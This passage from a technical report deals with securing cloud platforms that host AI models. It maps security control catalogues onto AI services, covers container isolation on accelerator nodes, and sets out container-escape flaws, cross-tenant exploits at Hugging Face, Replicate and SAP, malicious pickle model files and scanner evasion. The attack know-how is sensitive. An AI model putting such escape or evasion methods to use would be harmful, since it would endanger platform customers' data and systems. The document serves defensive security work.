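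MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) can be used in the meantime. It selects SP 800-53 controls for AI threats and covers language models. It changes only three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. It also considers each control separately for the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data, because the right question often differs between them. For example, access to a server and access to the training data on it may fall under the same control but need different checks.

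### ETSI EN 304 223 and the ISO standards

ETSI, a European standards organisation, instead wrote a standard specifically for AI, EN 304 223. It is based on a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The standard is aimed at developers, system operators and the people responsible for data.

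Readers can use EN 304 223 without already knowing a cloud catalogue. It also covers matters that are easy to miss when starting from one, such as documenting prompts and disposing of models as well as data. By contrast, the lifecycle described in BSI's AIC4 ends with operation. EN 304 223 gives less detail on the platform, however. Infrastructure security is one of its thirteen principles and has a handful of provisions, whereas C5:2026 has whole domains on it. A provider that followed only the ETSI standard would know that it must secure its infrastructure, but its engineers would need another document to learn how to configure a container host.

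Three ISO standards often appear beside these catalogues. ISO/IEC 27017 adds cloud-specific controls to the general information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, as Cyber Compliance Watch notes. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but certification doesn't establish that any deployed system is secure, according to *CEDAR-42001* (2026). The international committee on cloud computing began work on a further standard, on cloud support for AI services, in June 2026, according to *Information Technology*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, DIN.

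### A gap analysis for one service

Suppose a provider downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on one customer's support conversations and serves the result through an API. It runs the service in containers on accelerators that several customers share. The provider's security team wants to know how much of its existing cloud security catalogue still applies.

The team can sort topics into three groups. If an auditor who knows nothing about AI could properly check the existing control, it applies unchanged. If the control only needs to cover models, datasets and similar assets as well, it applies once someone adds them to the list of things it protects. If a provider could apply that extended control and still be exposed to the threat, the catalogue has no real counterpart for the topic.

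The analysis below uses all of SP 800-53, not just a baseline, and uses C5:2026 where it is more specific. For the last three topics, the table gives the nearest existing control.

| Topic | Existing control | Result | What the provider adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access to data centres | PE-3 | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Screening of staff | PS-3 | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Encryption in transit | SC-8 | Unchanged | Nothing |
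| Passwords and API keys | IA-5 | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Container images and hosts | C5 OPS-34, OPS-35 | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Least privilege | AC-6 | Once named | Separate identities for training and inference |
| Baseline configuration | CM-2 | Once named | Model version, adapter, training settings |
| Analysis before a change | CM-4 | Once named | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| Vulnerability scanning | RA-5 | Once named | Machine-learning libraries, model files |
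| Protection of stored data | SC-28 | Once named | Weights, checkpoints, tokenised copies |
| Origin of components | SR-4, C5 SSO-08 | Once named | Base model, training data |
| Data left in shared resources | SC-4 | Once named | Accelerator memory, cached prompts |
| Disposal of data | SI-12(3) | Once named | Checkpoints, fine-tuned weights |
| Hostile inputs, harmful outputs | SI-10, SI-15 | No counterpart | AICM's AIS-09 and AIS-10 |
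| Poisoned training examples | SI-7, SI-10(5) | No counterpart | Checks of the examples, tests for hidden triggers |
| Copying through the model's answers | SC-7(10) | No counterpart | Limits on queries, tests for memorised text |

Five controls apply unchanged, eight apply once somebody names the AI assets, and three topics have no counterpart. These proportions depend on which topics are compared. A full catalogue contains many more controls like PE-3, so a larger sample would show more reuse. Several of these results are open to dispute.

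CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse the effects of a change before making it. With ordinary software, engineers can often predict the effects by reading the altered code. They can learn little from reading a model's altered weights, and NIST warns that even minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, so they have to test the model instead. CM-4 still belongs in the middle group because it doesn't prescribe a method of analysis, and an enhancement, CM-4(1), already calls for a separate test environment.

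**Origin of components.** A provider can record where it got the base model and check that nobody has altered the file since. It usually can't find out what data the model was trained on because, as Kressel and colleagues complain, even commercial vendors describe their training data poorly. SR-4 covers the model's source and integrity but not its training data, which the table places under poisoned examples. SR-4 is outside the moderate baseline, so a provider can't assume it already has this control.

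Kressel and colleagues argue that a model which has changed after exposure to sensitive information must count as sensitive, because someone may be able to extract that information with the right queries. On that view, the weights are another copy of the conversations, and the existing control for data disposal works once they are on the disposal list. When the customer leaves, the provider deletes the adapter and its checkpoints. Removing one person's conversation while keeping the model is harder. The dependable remedy is to retrain without that conversation, a step that deletion procedures for ordinary files do not include.

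NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance disagree on how to handle hostile inputs. NIST lists SI-10, input validation, among the existing controls for predictive AI, while the Alliance wrote a new control, AIS-09. The Alliance's choice suits this service better. Conventional validation checks an input against a definition of what is acceptable, such as a date format, but a language model accepts any text, and a malicious instruction can be well-formed. NIST's choice makes more sense for a model that reads sensor measurements, where a temperature of 4,000 degrees is plainly wrong.

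**Poisoned training examples.** SI-7 can show that nobody altered the customer's file after the upload. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources, but here the trusted source is the customer, whose file contains support conversations, so anyone who has written to the support desk may have contributed a training example. The customer therefore has to help screen for poisoned examples, because it knows better than the provider what a normal conversation looks like.

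**Copying through answers.** NIST applies SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, to information that leaks as people use the model. That aim suits this service, but the usual safeguards don't achieve it. A firewall can stop a server from sending a large file to an unknown address, but this service has to send its answers to paying customers. The base weights are public, so the provider is concerned about the fine-tuned adapter and, above all, the conversations used to train it.

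If the team accepted NIST's reading of the last three topics, all three would join the middle group and every topic would have a counterpart. If it took a stricter view and decided that CM-4, SR-4 and SI-12(3) don't really cover the AI versions of their topics, six topics would have none. Ten of the sixteen topics remain reusable on either view.

A customer can run the same analysis from outside. For each of the eight controls in the middle group, it should ask whether the provider's audit covers the AI assets in the last column. A provider might truthfully report that it encrypts all stored customer data without having counted checkpoints as part of that data.

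### Is AI infrastructure just cloud infrastructure?

Some security engineers think that even the middle group treats AI as more special than it is. *Chapter 7 — Infrastructure*, from an online book on AI security, argues bluntly that inference endpoints correspond to web servers, model registries to container registries, and training pipelines to ordinary build pipelines, so known controls carry over. It mainly warns that a company that treats AI as special may create a separate team with separate rules, exempt AI projects from normal security reviews, and end up with a lower standard of security.

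The chapter opens with a healthcare company whose inference servers ran a compromised container image for months. The company is unnamed and the story unsourced, so it only illustrates the case for reusing existing controls. The open endpoint on Modal is better evidence, because it resulted from ordinary cloud mistakes. NIST's outline also supports reuse, since eleven AI examples required no change to the text of a control. Financial supervisors support it too. JD Supra's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* summarises guidance in which the German regulator BaFin expects banks to bring AI systems, including language models, into their existing frameworks for technology and supplier risk.

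Those who think cloud controls are not enough can point to threats that a well-run cloud platform doesn't stop. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors trained on conventional systems may overlook AI-specific weaknesses, because models are opaque and often respond differently to the same input. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) compared IT-Grundschutz, BSI's general collection of security measures, with the infrastructure part of a European framework for AI cybersecurity, and concluded that IT-Grundschutz needed four additional AI modules. This matters because the comparison concerned infrastructure, which the other camp considers settled. The consultancy usd, which sells AI security advice, also argues that traditional IT security is no longer enough by itself.

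Most of this evidence supports adding to the existing catalogues rather than replacing them. The four modules would become part of IT-Grundschutz. Kressel and colleagues use SP 800-53 and expect assessment teams to keep largely the same process. The evidence shows that the first camp is wrong to treat AI as incidental to every attack, but not that a hosted AI service needs its own catalogue.

The practical case for a separate standard is stronger. An extension can fall behind the catalogue it extends, as AIC4 has, leaving its users to reconcile the two. It is also of little use to an organisation that has never implemented the general catalogue. A small company that fine-tunes a model on rented machines would make more progress in its first month with ETSI's thirteen principles than with an overlay on nearly 300 controls.

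A provider that runs its own platform needs detailed controls for containers, keys and staff access whatever it hosts, and customers will ask for reports against catalogues they recognise. It should begin with the cloud catalogue, add the AI assets to its scope, and then read EN 304 223 for topics it has missed. The three topics without a counterpart will take more effort than the other thirteen. AIS-09 requires a provider to filter hostile prompts and measure the results, but no filter yet catches every such prompt.

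## Hardening containers and separating customers' workloads

In the gap analysis, the controls on container images and hosts apply unchanged. An auditor would ask the same questions about an accelerator node, but the provider will find them harder to answer. A container that uses a graphics processor needs a driver in the host's kernel, device files from the host, and set-up programs that run with full privileges on the host. All of these weaken the boundary between container and host that the controls are supposed to protect.

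The usual baseline is SP 800-190, which Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017), in *Application container security guide*, wrote for NIST. The agency's own summary, by Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017), in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, lists its levels of countermeasures as image, registry, orchestrator, container, host operating system and hardware. Three later sets of rules add detail:

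- The Kubernetes project's Pod Security Standards define three levels of strictness, called privileged, baseline and restricted. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts, and consists of one or more containers that share a network address.
- BSI's IT-Grundschutz has a module on containers (SYS.1.6) and another on Kubernetes (APP.4.4). IG BvC, a German public-sector group on running containers, uses the 2023 editions of both as its foundation.
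- C5:2026 has the criteria OPS-34 and OPS-35.

Nearly all of this work falls to the provider. The main exception is the image, which the customer often supplies.

### Images and registries

An image, the package of files from which a container starts, should hold only the programs and libraries that the application needs. Developers build and test the image, have it approved, sign it and send it to a registry, the store from which nodes fetch images. Nobody alters the container once it is running. To patch it, developers build a new image and the orchestrator replaces the old container. Chandramouli and colleagues point out that this makes developers, not the operations team, largely responsible for patching. On a platform that hosts customers' applications, the developers work for the customer, so the provider can keep its own hosts fully patched and still run thousands of outdated programs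 in customers' containers.

According to KolTEQ, C5:2026 adds an inventory of containers, a regulated process for changes, secure storage of signing keys, and scans of each image and its dependencies.

The first difference on an accelerator node is the size of the container image. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI applications on three hosting platforms commonly contain tens of gigabytes of model weights. Such images take a long time to scan, copy and start, which tempts everyone to patch less often. The provider can offer to store the weights separately and attach them to the container as read-only files. Patching a library then leaves the weights unchanged. However, the image's signature no longer covers the weights, so the platform has to check them another way.

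Loading time has also led developers to make bad security decisions. Replicate, one of the three platforms, didn't charge for the loading time of public applications. Gu and colleagues think this is probably why one developer made public an application that was meant to be private, protecting it with a password written into the code that anyone who downloaded the image could read. Gu and colleagues found 65 applications on Replicate and Hugging Face with passwords written into their code.

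Images leak other secrets too. The same study found 357 different access tokens in the images of Hugging Face applications and 393 in Replicate's. One official Replicate application contained a token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and that token was also in the images of 76 other applications. Removing a secret in a later build step doesn't help, because an image keeps its earlier layers. The customer should keep secrets out of the build, and the provider should scan for them on upload.

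SP 800-190 calls for encrypted connections to the registry, authentication and the removal of stale images. A platform with many tenants must also stop one customer's build job from overwriting another customer's images. The build needs as much isolation as the finished container because it also runs the customer's code. Gu and colleagues found applications that mined cryptocurrency while the platform was still building their image, so checks on running containers didn't detect the mining.

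### The orchestrator

SP 800-190 tells operators to limit administrators' rights, separate network traffic, and avoid mixing workloads of different sensitivity on one host. APP.4.4 requires operators to plan how they will separate applications before the cluster goes into service, and to base the plan on how much protection the applications need. For very high needs, BSI recommends separate clusters or dedicated nodes.

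A Kubernetes namespace is an administrative group within a cluster, with its own permissions and limits. It is unrelated to the kernel feature of the same name, which hides one container's processes from another. Putting two customers in different Kubernetes namespaces stops them from managing each other's pods, but their programs may still share a kernel.

Kubernetes also needs a device plugin on every node to assign accelerators to containers. The plugin reports which processors are free and specifies which device files to place in a container. Driver installers and plugins typically need privileged access or directories from the host, which both the baseline and the restricted level forbid, so the provider has to exempt them. It should put them in their own namespace, limit the exemption to that namespace, and keep customers out of it. Exempting the whole cluster is quicker, but it lets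 every customer's pod request the same rights. Customers' pods don't need those rights because the plugin does the privileged work for them.

Separating network traffic is harder. Kubernetes network policies specify which pods may communicate, but they only affect ordinary internet-protocol traffic. Large models often run across several nodes that exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data between machines without passing it through the kernel. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, describe this problem on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol. Its network policies did not cover RDMA traffic, and without changes, all containers on a node shared the host's fast network devices.

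They adopted a published fix that changes the network driver and its libraries. Each container gets its own access service, which the driver ties to the container's kernel network namespace. A program inside the container can't alter that namespace. Each workload also gets a numeric label, and when enforcement is on, the network delivers traffic only between endpoints with the same label. Users request this separation by adding a line to their workload's configuration. A commercial provider should add the line automatically, because a customer who forgets it may also harm other customers.

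Few providers have Isambard-AI's hardware, but any provider that uses RDMA can run the same test. The provider writes a network policy that blocks communication between two pods, then tries to connect them over the RDMA network.

### Containers and hosts

The baseline level of the Pod Security Standards forbids privileged containers, directories mounted from the host, and the use of the host's process and network namespaces. The restricted level also requires the program to run as an ordinary user, removes nearly all of the partial administrator rights that Linux calls capabilities, and requires a filter on system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel). A provider should enforce the restricted level for customers' pods. Some ready-made machine-learning images are built to run with administrator rights and will fail at this level, so the customer has to rebuild them.

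NIST's companion report to SP 800-190, by Chandramouli and colleagues, goes further on system calls. It describes a list of permitted calls for each container, based on the type of application, and a list of forbidden calls, such as those that load kernel modules, reboot the host or mount file systems. This works less well with accelerators, because a program communicates with the driver mostly through a single general-purpose system call that carries many different commands. A filter using these lists has to allow that call and can inspect little of what it carries.

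For applications with high protection needs, APP.4.4 recommends restarting pods so that none runs for more than 24 hours. A restart removes anything an intruder has planted in the running container. Restarts are more disruptive for a model that takes minutes to load than for a small web server, but a provider can restart copies one at a time to keep the service available.

The host should run a minimal operating system with only what the containers need. C5:2026 also restricts access to the host through formal roles and requires monitoring of how running containers behave. Accelerator drivers make it harder to keep the host small because they add a large body of code to the kernel, and every container with access to the accelerator can send commands to that code. Updating the driver normally means stopping every workload that uses the accelerator. A provider without spare nodes will keep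 postponing the update, so spare capacity improves security.

### What went wrong in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

A container needs the host's device files and driver libraries to use an NVIDIA processor. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies them while the container starts. It does this with administrator rights on the host, and it also handles files and settings from the customer's image. The cloud security company Wiz found two critical flaws that arose from this combination.

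The first, CVE-2024-0132, became public in September 2024. The toolkit checked a location in the container's file system before using it, and a crafted image could change what that location referred to in between. The toolkit would then expose the host's file system inside the container, and an attacker could use that access to take over the host. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, so it issued another in early 2025.

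Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the second flaw, CVE-2025-23266. While preparing a container, the host can run small helper programs called hooks. One of the toolkit's hooks ran with full rights on the host but inherited its environment variables (named settings) from the customer's image. On Linux, one such variable makes a program load an extra library before it does anything else. The hook therefore loaded a library from the customer's image and ran it as the host's administrator. Wiz demonstrated the attack with a three-line build file.

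*CVE-2025-23266* by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes a July 2025 assessment by the American agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation but rated the technical impact as total. The danger was greatest on platforms that run customers' own images on shared accelerators.

A provider that had followed the baseline would have had mixed results:

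| Control | Effect on CVE-2025-23266 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user, no capabilities, system-call filter | None: these restrict the customer's program, and the hook ran before it |
| Network policies, no public address | None: the attack arrives inside the image |
| Signed images | Useful if the provider builds or reviews every image; useless if it signs whatever customers upload |
| Image scanning | Useful only with a rule against that particular variable |
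| Patching | Effective once the fix was out |
| A separate node for each customer | The attacker takes over a node that no other customer uses |
| A virtual machine for each customer | The attacker becomes administrator of their own virtual machine |

Every baseline should include patching, but operators couldn't patch this flaw when it was first reported. Wiz reported it on 17 May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. For those 59 days, at least two companies knew about the flaw while operators had no official fix. After that, operators could update the toolkit or switch off the faulty hook.

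Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and that a platform with several tenants needs at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security products, but the table supports its conclusion. Only the controls that kept other customers off the attacker's kernel would have limited the damage without advance knowledge of the flaw.

### Cross-tenant access at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP in 2024

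But a kernel boundary is not enough. In the first half of 2024, Wiz's researchers showed that they could access other customers' data on three AI platforms without exploiting a kernel flaw. They ran code on each service, as a customer would, and then explored what that code could reach.

Wiz's researchers uploaded a model file to Hugging Face that ran their code when the inference service loaded it. From the container, they could reach the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a machine fetches its own credentials. Those credentials let them pose as the node and read secrets in the Kubernetes cluster. The missing control was a setting that blocks containers from reaching the node's metadata address. Through Hugging Face's separate service for hosting applications, the researchers also reached an internal registry. Its permissions weren't limited to one customer, so they could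 have overwritten other customers' images. Hugging Face closed both paths before Wiz published its findings.

At Replicate, the researchers' container shared its network with another container, which had an open, authenticated connection to a queue of customers' requests. The traffic wasn't encrypted, and the researchers had enough network privileges to listen in and insert their own commands, so they could have read other customers' prompts and changed the results. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker could also have stolen private models. The restricted level would have removed the privilege that allowed eavesdropping. Replicate responded by encrypting internal traffic and removing those network privileges from model containers.

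SAP AI Core, a managed platform for business customers, had stricter rules. It refused privileged containers and containers that ran as administrator, and a proxy filtered each container's traffic. But customers could run containers under any other user identity, including the proxy's own, whose traffic bypassed the filter. The internal services behind the filter required no password. The researchers reached customers' files and cloud credentials, and eventually gained administrator rights over the cluster. SAP fixed the reported flaws by May 2024, two months before publication.

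The SAP case shows the limits of a checklist. The restricted level would have accepted the researchers' pod, since it requires an ordinary user but doesn't specify which one. A provider that gives a particular identity special treatment has to stop customers from using it. The internal services also needed their own passwords, because their only protection was a filter in front of them.

Wiz says that in early 2025 it used flaws similar to those in NVIDIA's toolkit to escape containers and reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean.

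### Three application platforms in 2026

In June 2026, Gu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese security company QI-ANXIN, made a broader study of Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, which all let developers publish AI applications for others to use. The platforms documented little of their design, so the researchers read the available documentation, studied open-source components, and deployed a private test application that looked like a chatbot but ran whatever the user typed as a command. They used it to examine privileges, network isolation and the handling of secrets from inside the container, and recorded its network traffic. They also scanned the code, images and metadata of 972,546 public applications.

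None of the three platforms properly isolated the users of a single application instance from each other. Requests from different people could share a container, its logs and its running program. The platforms also left it to developers to delete temporary files between sessions. A visitor who manages to run code in the application can then read the next visitor's documents.

This happens when an application passes a visitor's text to a command line unchecked. The scan flagged 1,442 possible cases. The researchers checked 300 by hand and confirmed 83, so if the sample is representative, about 400 are real. Another 139,475 applications used versions of Gradio, a popular toolkit for building web interfaces, with known flaws that let outsiders run code. That count is based only on version numbers, so many of those applications may not be exploitable.

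All three platforms use Kubernetes, and the researchers found no gaps in the separation between applications when they tested for failures of network isolation, exposed service-account tokens and insecure storage mounts. This is encouraging after 2024, especially for Replicate and Hugging Face. But these tests covered only known configuration mistakes. The study doesn't report any attempt to attack the kernel, the accelerator driver or the toolkit, so it provides little evidence of whether the platforms would withstand another flaw like CVE-2025-23266.

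Customers' data also crossed between applications and accounts at higher layers, where Kubernetes has no influence:

- Any Hugging Face user could read the running logs of any public application, although the website hid the button. The scan found 9,372 applications that log what users type, among them 62 that log medical details. Replicate's logs were readable to anyone with a random 26-character identifier, while ModelScope restricted them to administrators.
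- An access token for a private Hugging Face application stayed valid for up to 24 hours after the owner had deleted the application and the account. An attacker could register an organisation's likely name early, obtain a token, delete everything and wait for the real organisation to arrive.
- A user who let one Hugging Face application use the camera could unknowingly give the same permission to the next application, because both ran inside the same website.

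Hugging Face paid the researchers $2,369 for reporting the flaws. Providers can prevent most of these leaks by restricting logs to the application's owner, revoking tokens when ownership changes, and refusing to reissue the names of deleted accounts. A customer with sensitive data can run a private copy of a public application to avoid sharing an instance with strangers. The copy includes any malicious code in the original, so the customer has to read the code first.

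All three platforms also let applications connect to any internet address through the standard web ports. An intruder can use the same ports to send out stolen data or control the container from outside. Many applications need the web to fetch models or call other services, so blocking the ports isn't a solution. It is better to allow outbound traffic only to a list of named destinations. The provider has to build the setting, and the customer has to fill in the list, since only the customer knows what the application needs. Such a list would have hindered the intruders on Modal even with the endpoint exposed.

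### Comparing the isolation technologies

A provider can run a customer's code in five main ways. Three have already come up: ordinary containers, gVisor's substitute kernel and Firecracker's microVMs. The fourth, Kata Containers, also gives each pod a small virtual machine, but fits into Kubernetes in place of the normal container runtime. The fifth is a dedicated host, a whole machine for one customer.

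| | What an attacker must break to reach other customers | Accelerator support | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The shared kernel, its drivers or a set-up program | Full | Very low |
| gVisor | The substitute kernel and then the host; with an accelerator, possibly just the host's driver | Supported NVIDIA drivers and functions only | High for system calls and files, low for long calculations |
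| Kata | The hypervisor | Whole processor assigned to the virtual machine | A second kernel's memory, slower start |
| Firecracker | A small hypervisor | Not part of the original design | Under 5 megabytes and about an eighth of a second per machine |
| Dedicated host | The network or the control plane | Full | None in speed, but idle capacity costs money |

*The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that system calls took 2.2 times as long under gVisor as in an ordinary container, large downloads 2.8 times and opening a file 216 times. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling, so the last figure is out of date. It also overstates the slowdown for model serving, because an inference server opens its weights once and then spends most of its time calculating on the accelerator. Firecracker's overhead figures, which its developers at Amazon published in 2020, are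 for small serverless functions without accelerators. Neither study measured a language model, so a provider should time its own model under each option, including the first request after startup.

Accelerators change the ranking of isolation methods more than speed does. gVisor supports NVIDIA processors by passing a program's driver commands to the host's driver. It forwards only some commands, but a flaw in one of those can still expose the host's kernel. gVisor also provides no isolation until the customer's program starts, so a platform that used it but still ran the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's faulty hook on the host would have had little protection from CVE-2025-23266.

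With Kata, the driver can run inside the customer's virtual machine. A flaw in it then endangers only that customer, and each customer can have a different driver version. However, the virtual machine normally gets the entire processor, so the provider can't fill idle time with other customers' requests. Some processors can be divided in hardware, which lets the provider use some of that idle capacity but may still allow leaks through shared chips and memory. KolTEQ notes that Kata is also the basis of Confidential Containers, a project that brings confidential computing to Kubernetes.

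A dedicated host keeps other customers' data off the machine, but an intruder who takes over the host still gets its credentials. The Hugging Face case of 2024 shows that such credentials can give access beyond the host. The host needs an identity that can't read other customers' secrets, and operators must configure the network as if the host were hostile.

### Choosing by how far the code is trusted

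SYS.1.6 requires an operator to check whether the isolation of its containers is good enough for the systems and data in them. For high protection needs, BSI suggests three measures in order of increasing effectiveness: assigning containers to fixed hosts, running them under a hypervisor, and giving a single container its own host. BSI leaves the choice to the operator, and for an AI platform that choice depends on who wrote the code that runs on the node.

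- If the provider wrote or reviewed all of it and customers only send data, ordinary containers at the restricted level are enough. Hosted inference on a model the provider chose belongs here.
- If customers bring code that doesn't need an accelerator, the provider should use gVisor or a microVM.
- If customers bring code that does need one, each customer should get a virtual machine with its own processor. gVisor is a defensible second choice for a provider that updates its drivers within days and accepts the remaining exposure.
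- If the provider expects the code to be hostile, or a leak would ruin the customer, the work belongs on a dedicated host with its own credentials and a short list of outbound destinations. Tests of AI agents' hacking skills are an example.

The isolation a node needs depends on the least trusted program running on it. A provider that runs its own inference server beside a customer's container has to protect the server from that container, however carefully it wrote the server. Model files can contain hidden code, so a service that loads customers' model files may also be running their code.

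In the earlier fine-tuning example, the provider's own program trains on the customer's ten thousand conversations, so an ordinary container is enough. If the provider later lets customers upload their own training scripts, the same job needs a virtual machine. A customer who is told only that workloads run "in isolated containers" should ask whether other customers' code runs on the same kernel.

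## Checking the models, datasets and code that enter the platform

Files that look like data can contain code that runs on a node. A model file can run commands on the machine that opens it, and a dataset can include its own loading script. A provider should therefore treat everything it downloads or its customers upload as untrusted input.

### The intake, step by step

Suppose the provider wants to offer a new open-weight model from a public hub such as Hugging Face. The model goes through seven steps before any customer can use it:

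1. Fetch. An isolated intake machine, with no credentials for the rest of the platform, downloads one exact version. It records the hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.
2. Identify. The machine works out the format from the file's contents, because anyone can change a file's name. It also compares the file with its published description.
3. Scan. Scanners look for known malware, leaked passwords and hidden code.
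4. Convert. The machine rewrites the weights in a format that can't hold code, then checks that both versions give the same answers to a set of test inputs.
5. Sign. The provider signs the converted files with its own key.
6. Store. The model registry accepts only signed files, and lets inference servers read them but not change them.
7. Load. The inference server checks the signature and refuses files that don't match.

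The provider does all of this for the models in its own catalogue. When a customer uploads a model, the customer is responsible for where it came from, and the provider runs the intake checks. On a platform that hosts customers' applications, a container may download its model at start-up, bypassing the provider's intake checks. The customer then has to check the model, and the provider has to rely on isolation.

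Identification takes little effort and catches more than one might expect. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository that was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights. Its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes long and opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine. People downloaded it 108 times in three days before anyone noticed. Conversion needs the most care, because opening the original file may run any code in it. The provider should convert the file in a sandbox with no network access and delete the sandbox afterwards.

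### Why some model files can run code

Many models still come as pickle files. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. When a program loads the file, an interpreter follows these instructions, which can include importing a function and calling it with a given value. Harmless files use them to rebuild arrays of numbers, but a malicious file can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands. Those commands have all the rights of the program that loaded the file, and they can run before anyone has sent the model a request.

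The safetensors format has no way to express instructions such as "import" or "call". A file starts with a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory.

Other formats fall between these two. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats that popular machine-learning frameworks recommend:

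| Format | Contents | Can it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, as used by PyTorch and scikit-learn | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Yes, by design |
| The same PyTorch file with the restricted loader | The loader accepts only arrays and simple values | It shouldn't |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, plus weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive in "safe mode" | A description of the model, plus weights | It shouldn't |
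| ONNX | A graph limited to predefined operations | It shouldn't |

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that their makers presented as secure, including Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let a crafted file run code. They also surveyed practitioners and found that reassuring names and documentation strongly affect how safe people feel. A provider should use the restricted loading settings but still load unfamiliar files in a sandbox.

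Safetensors avoids the problem partly because the file holds the model's weights but not the program that computes with them. Usually a standard library supplies that program, but some repositories ship their own, which Hugging Face's Transformers library can run if the `trust_remote_code` setting is on. The provider should keep this setting off and have an engineer read any custom code before adding it to the platform. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only 6.6% of models had adopted safetensors, so a platform that accepts uploads should expect to convert many of them to that format.

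### How often scanners miss malicious files

Most scanners read a file without running it and compare the functions it would import with a list of dangerous ones. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which instead loads and runs each model in an isolated process and monitors its requests to the operating system. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, among 145,000 uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026. Ali and Case then ran four ordinary scanners on those 41 models.

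They also ran all five tools on an older collection with known answers. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) separately tested three of these tools on files they had built themselves. The table combines the results.

| Tool | Caught, of 41 found on Hugging Face | Caught, of 84 known malicious files | False alarms, of 252 harmless files | Caught, of 70 purpose-built malicious cases | False alarms, of 65 purpose-built harmless cases |
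|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 | 16 | 22 | 0 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 | 16 | – | – |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 | 252 | 60 | 50 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 | 91 | 70 | 60 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 | – | – |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column is uninformative because the files were selected using ModelShield. Its 37 misses in the next column overstate how many harmful files it missed. In 23 of those files, the hidden code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message, and another file was harmless but wrongly labelled. Still, a tool that monitors behaviour can't detect code that doesn't run during the test because it is set to run on a particular date or needs a library the test machine lacks.

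Fickling's results range from 2 of 84 to 60 of 70, mostly because it can't open some kinds of archive. A provider choosing a scanner should therefore test it on the file types it receives rather than rely on a published accuracy figure.

ModelScan often gives no verdict, a more dangerous problem that its row obscures. Its verdicts on the purpose-built cases were all correct, but it gave one for only 67 of the 135, and it didn't finish analyzing 48 malicious cases. A pipeline that admits any file the scanner doesn't flag would have let in all 48. The pipeline has to reject a file that gets no verdict, or at least send it to another scanner. ModelAudit and Fickling each caught all 48.

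The false alarms partly reflect a disagreement about what a scanner is for. Lan and colleagues counted a warning as false if the file did no harm, even if it used functions that could. A provider that imports thirty models a year can reject every such file and ask for safetensors instead, but a public hub can't. When Ali and Case ran the four ordinary scanners on 10,000 models from their scan, the scanners together flagged 565, of which only 8 were malicious, so someone has to check about 70 flagged models to find one malicious one. ModelShield caught 5 of those 8, so neither method replaces the other.

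Malicious models are rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 confirmed cases among 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models, and Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 on Hugging Face. These rates are about three and four in 10,000, not counting any malicious models that both tools missed.

Running each model takes longer than reading it, but the median was 12.3 seconds, which is practical even for a hub. The test has to include inference, because 19 of the 41 models behaved suspiciously only during inference. Ali and Case limited files to 5 gigabytes, so a provider of large language models would need bigger machines and more time.

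Attackers can test their files against the same scanners before uploading them. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built files that got past scanners in up to 63% of cases and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader. Conversion is the better defence because it outputs only numbers, whatever the original file tried to do in the sandbox, so it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

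### The fake OpenAI repository and reused names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal data in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a copy on Hugging Face under the account name "Open-OSS". According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the copy had almost the same description as the original but included a script that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows computers. Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that the copy topped Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the download count was probably inflated, so popularity is poor evidence that a repository is genuine. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face disabled the repository. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging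 Face repo posed as OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly identical scripts.

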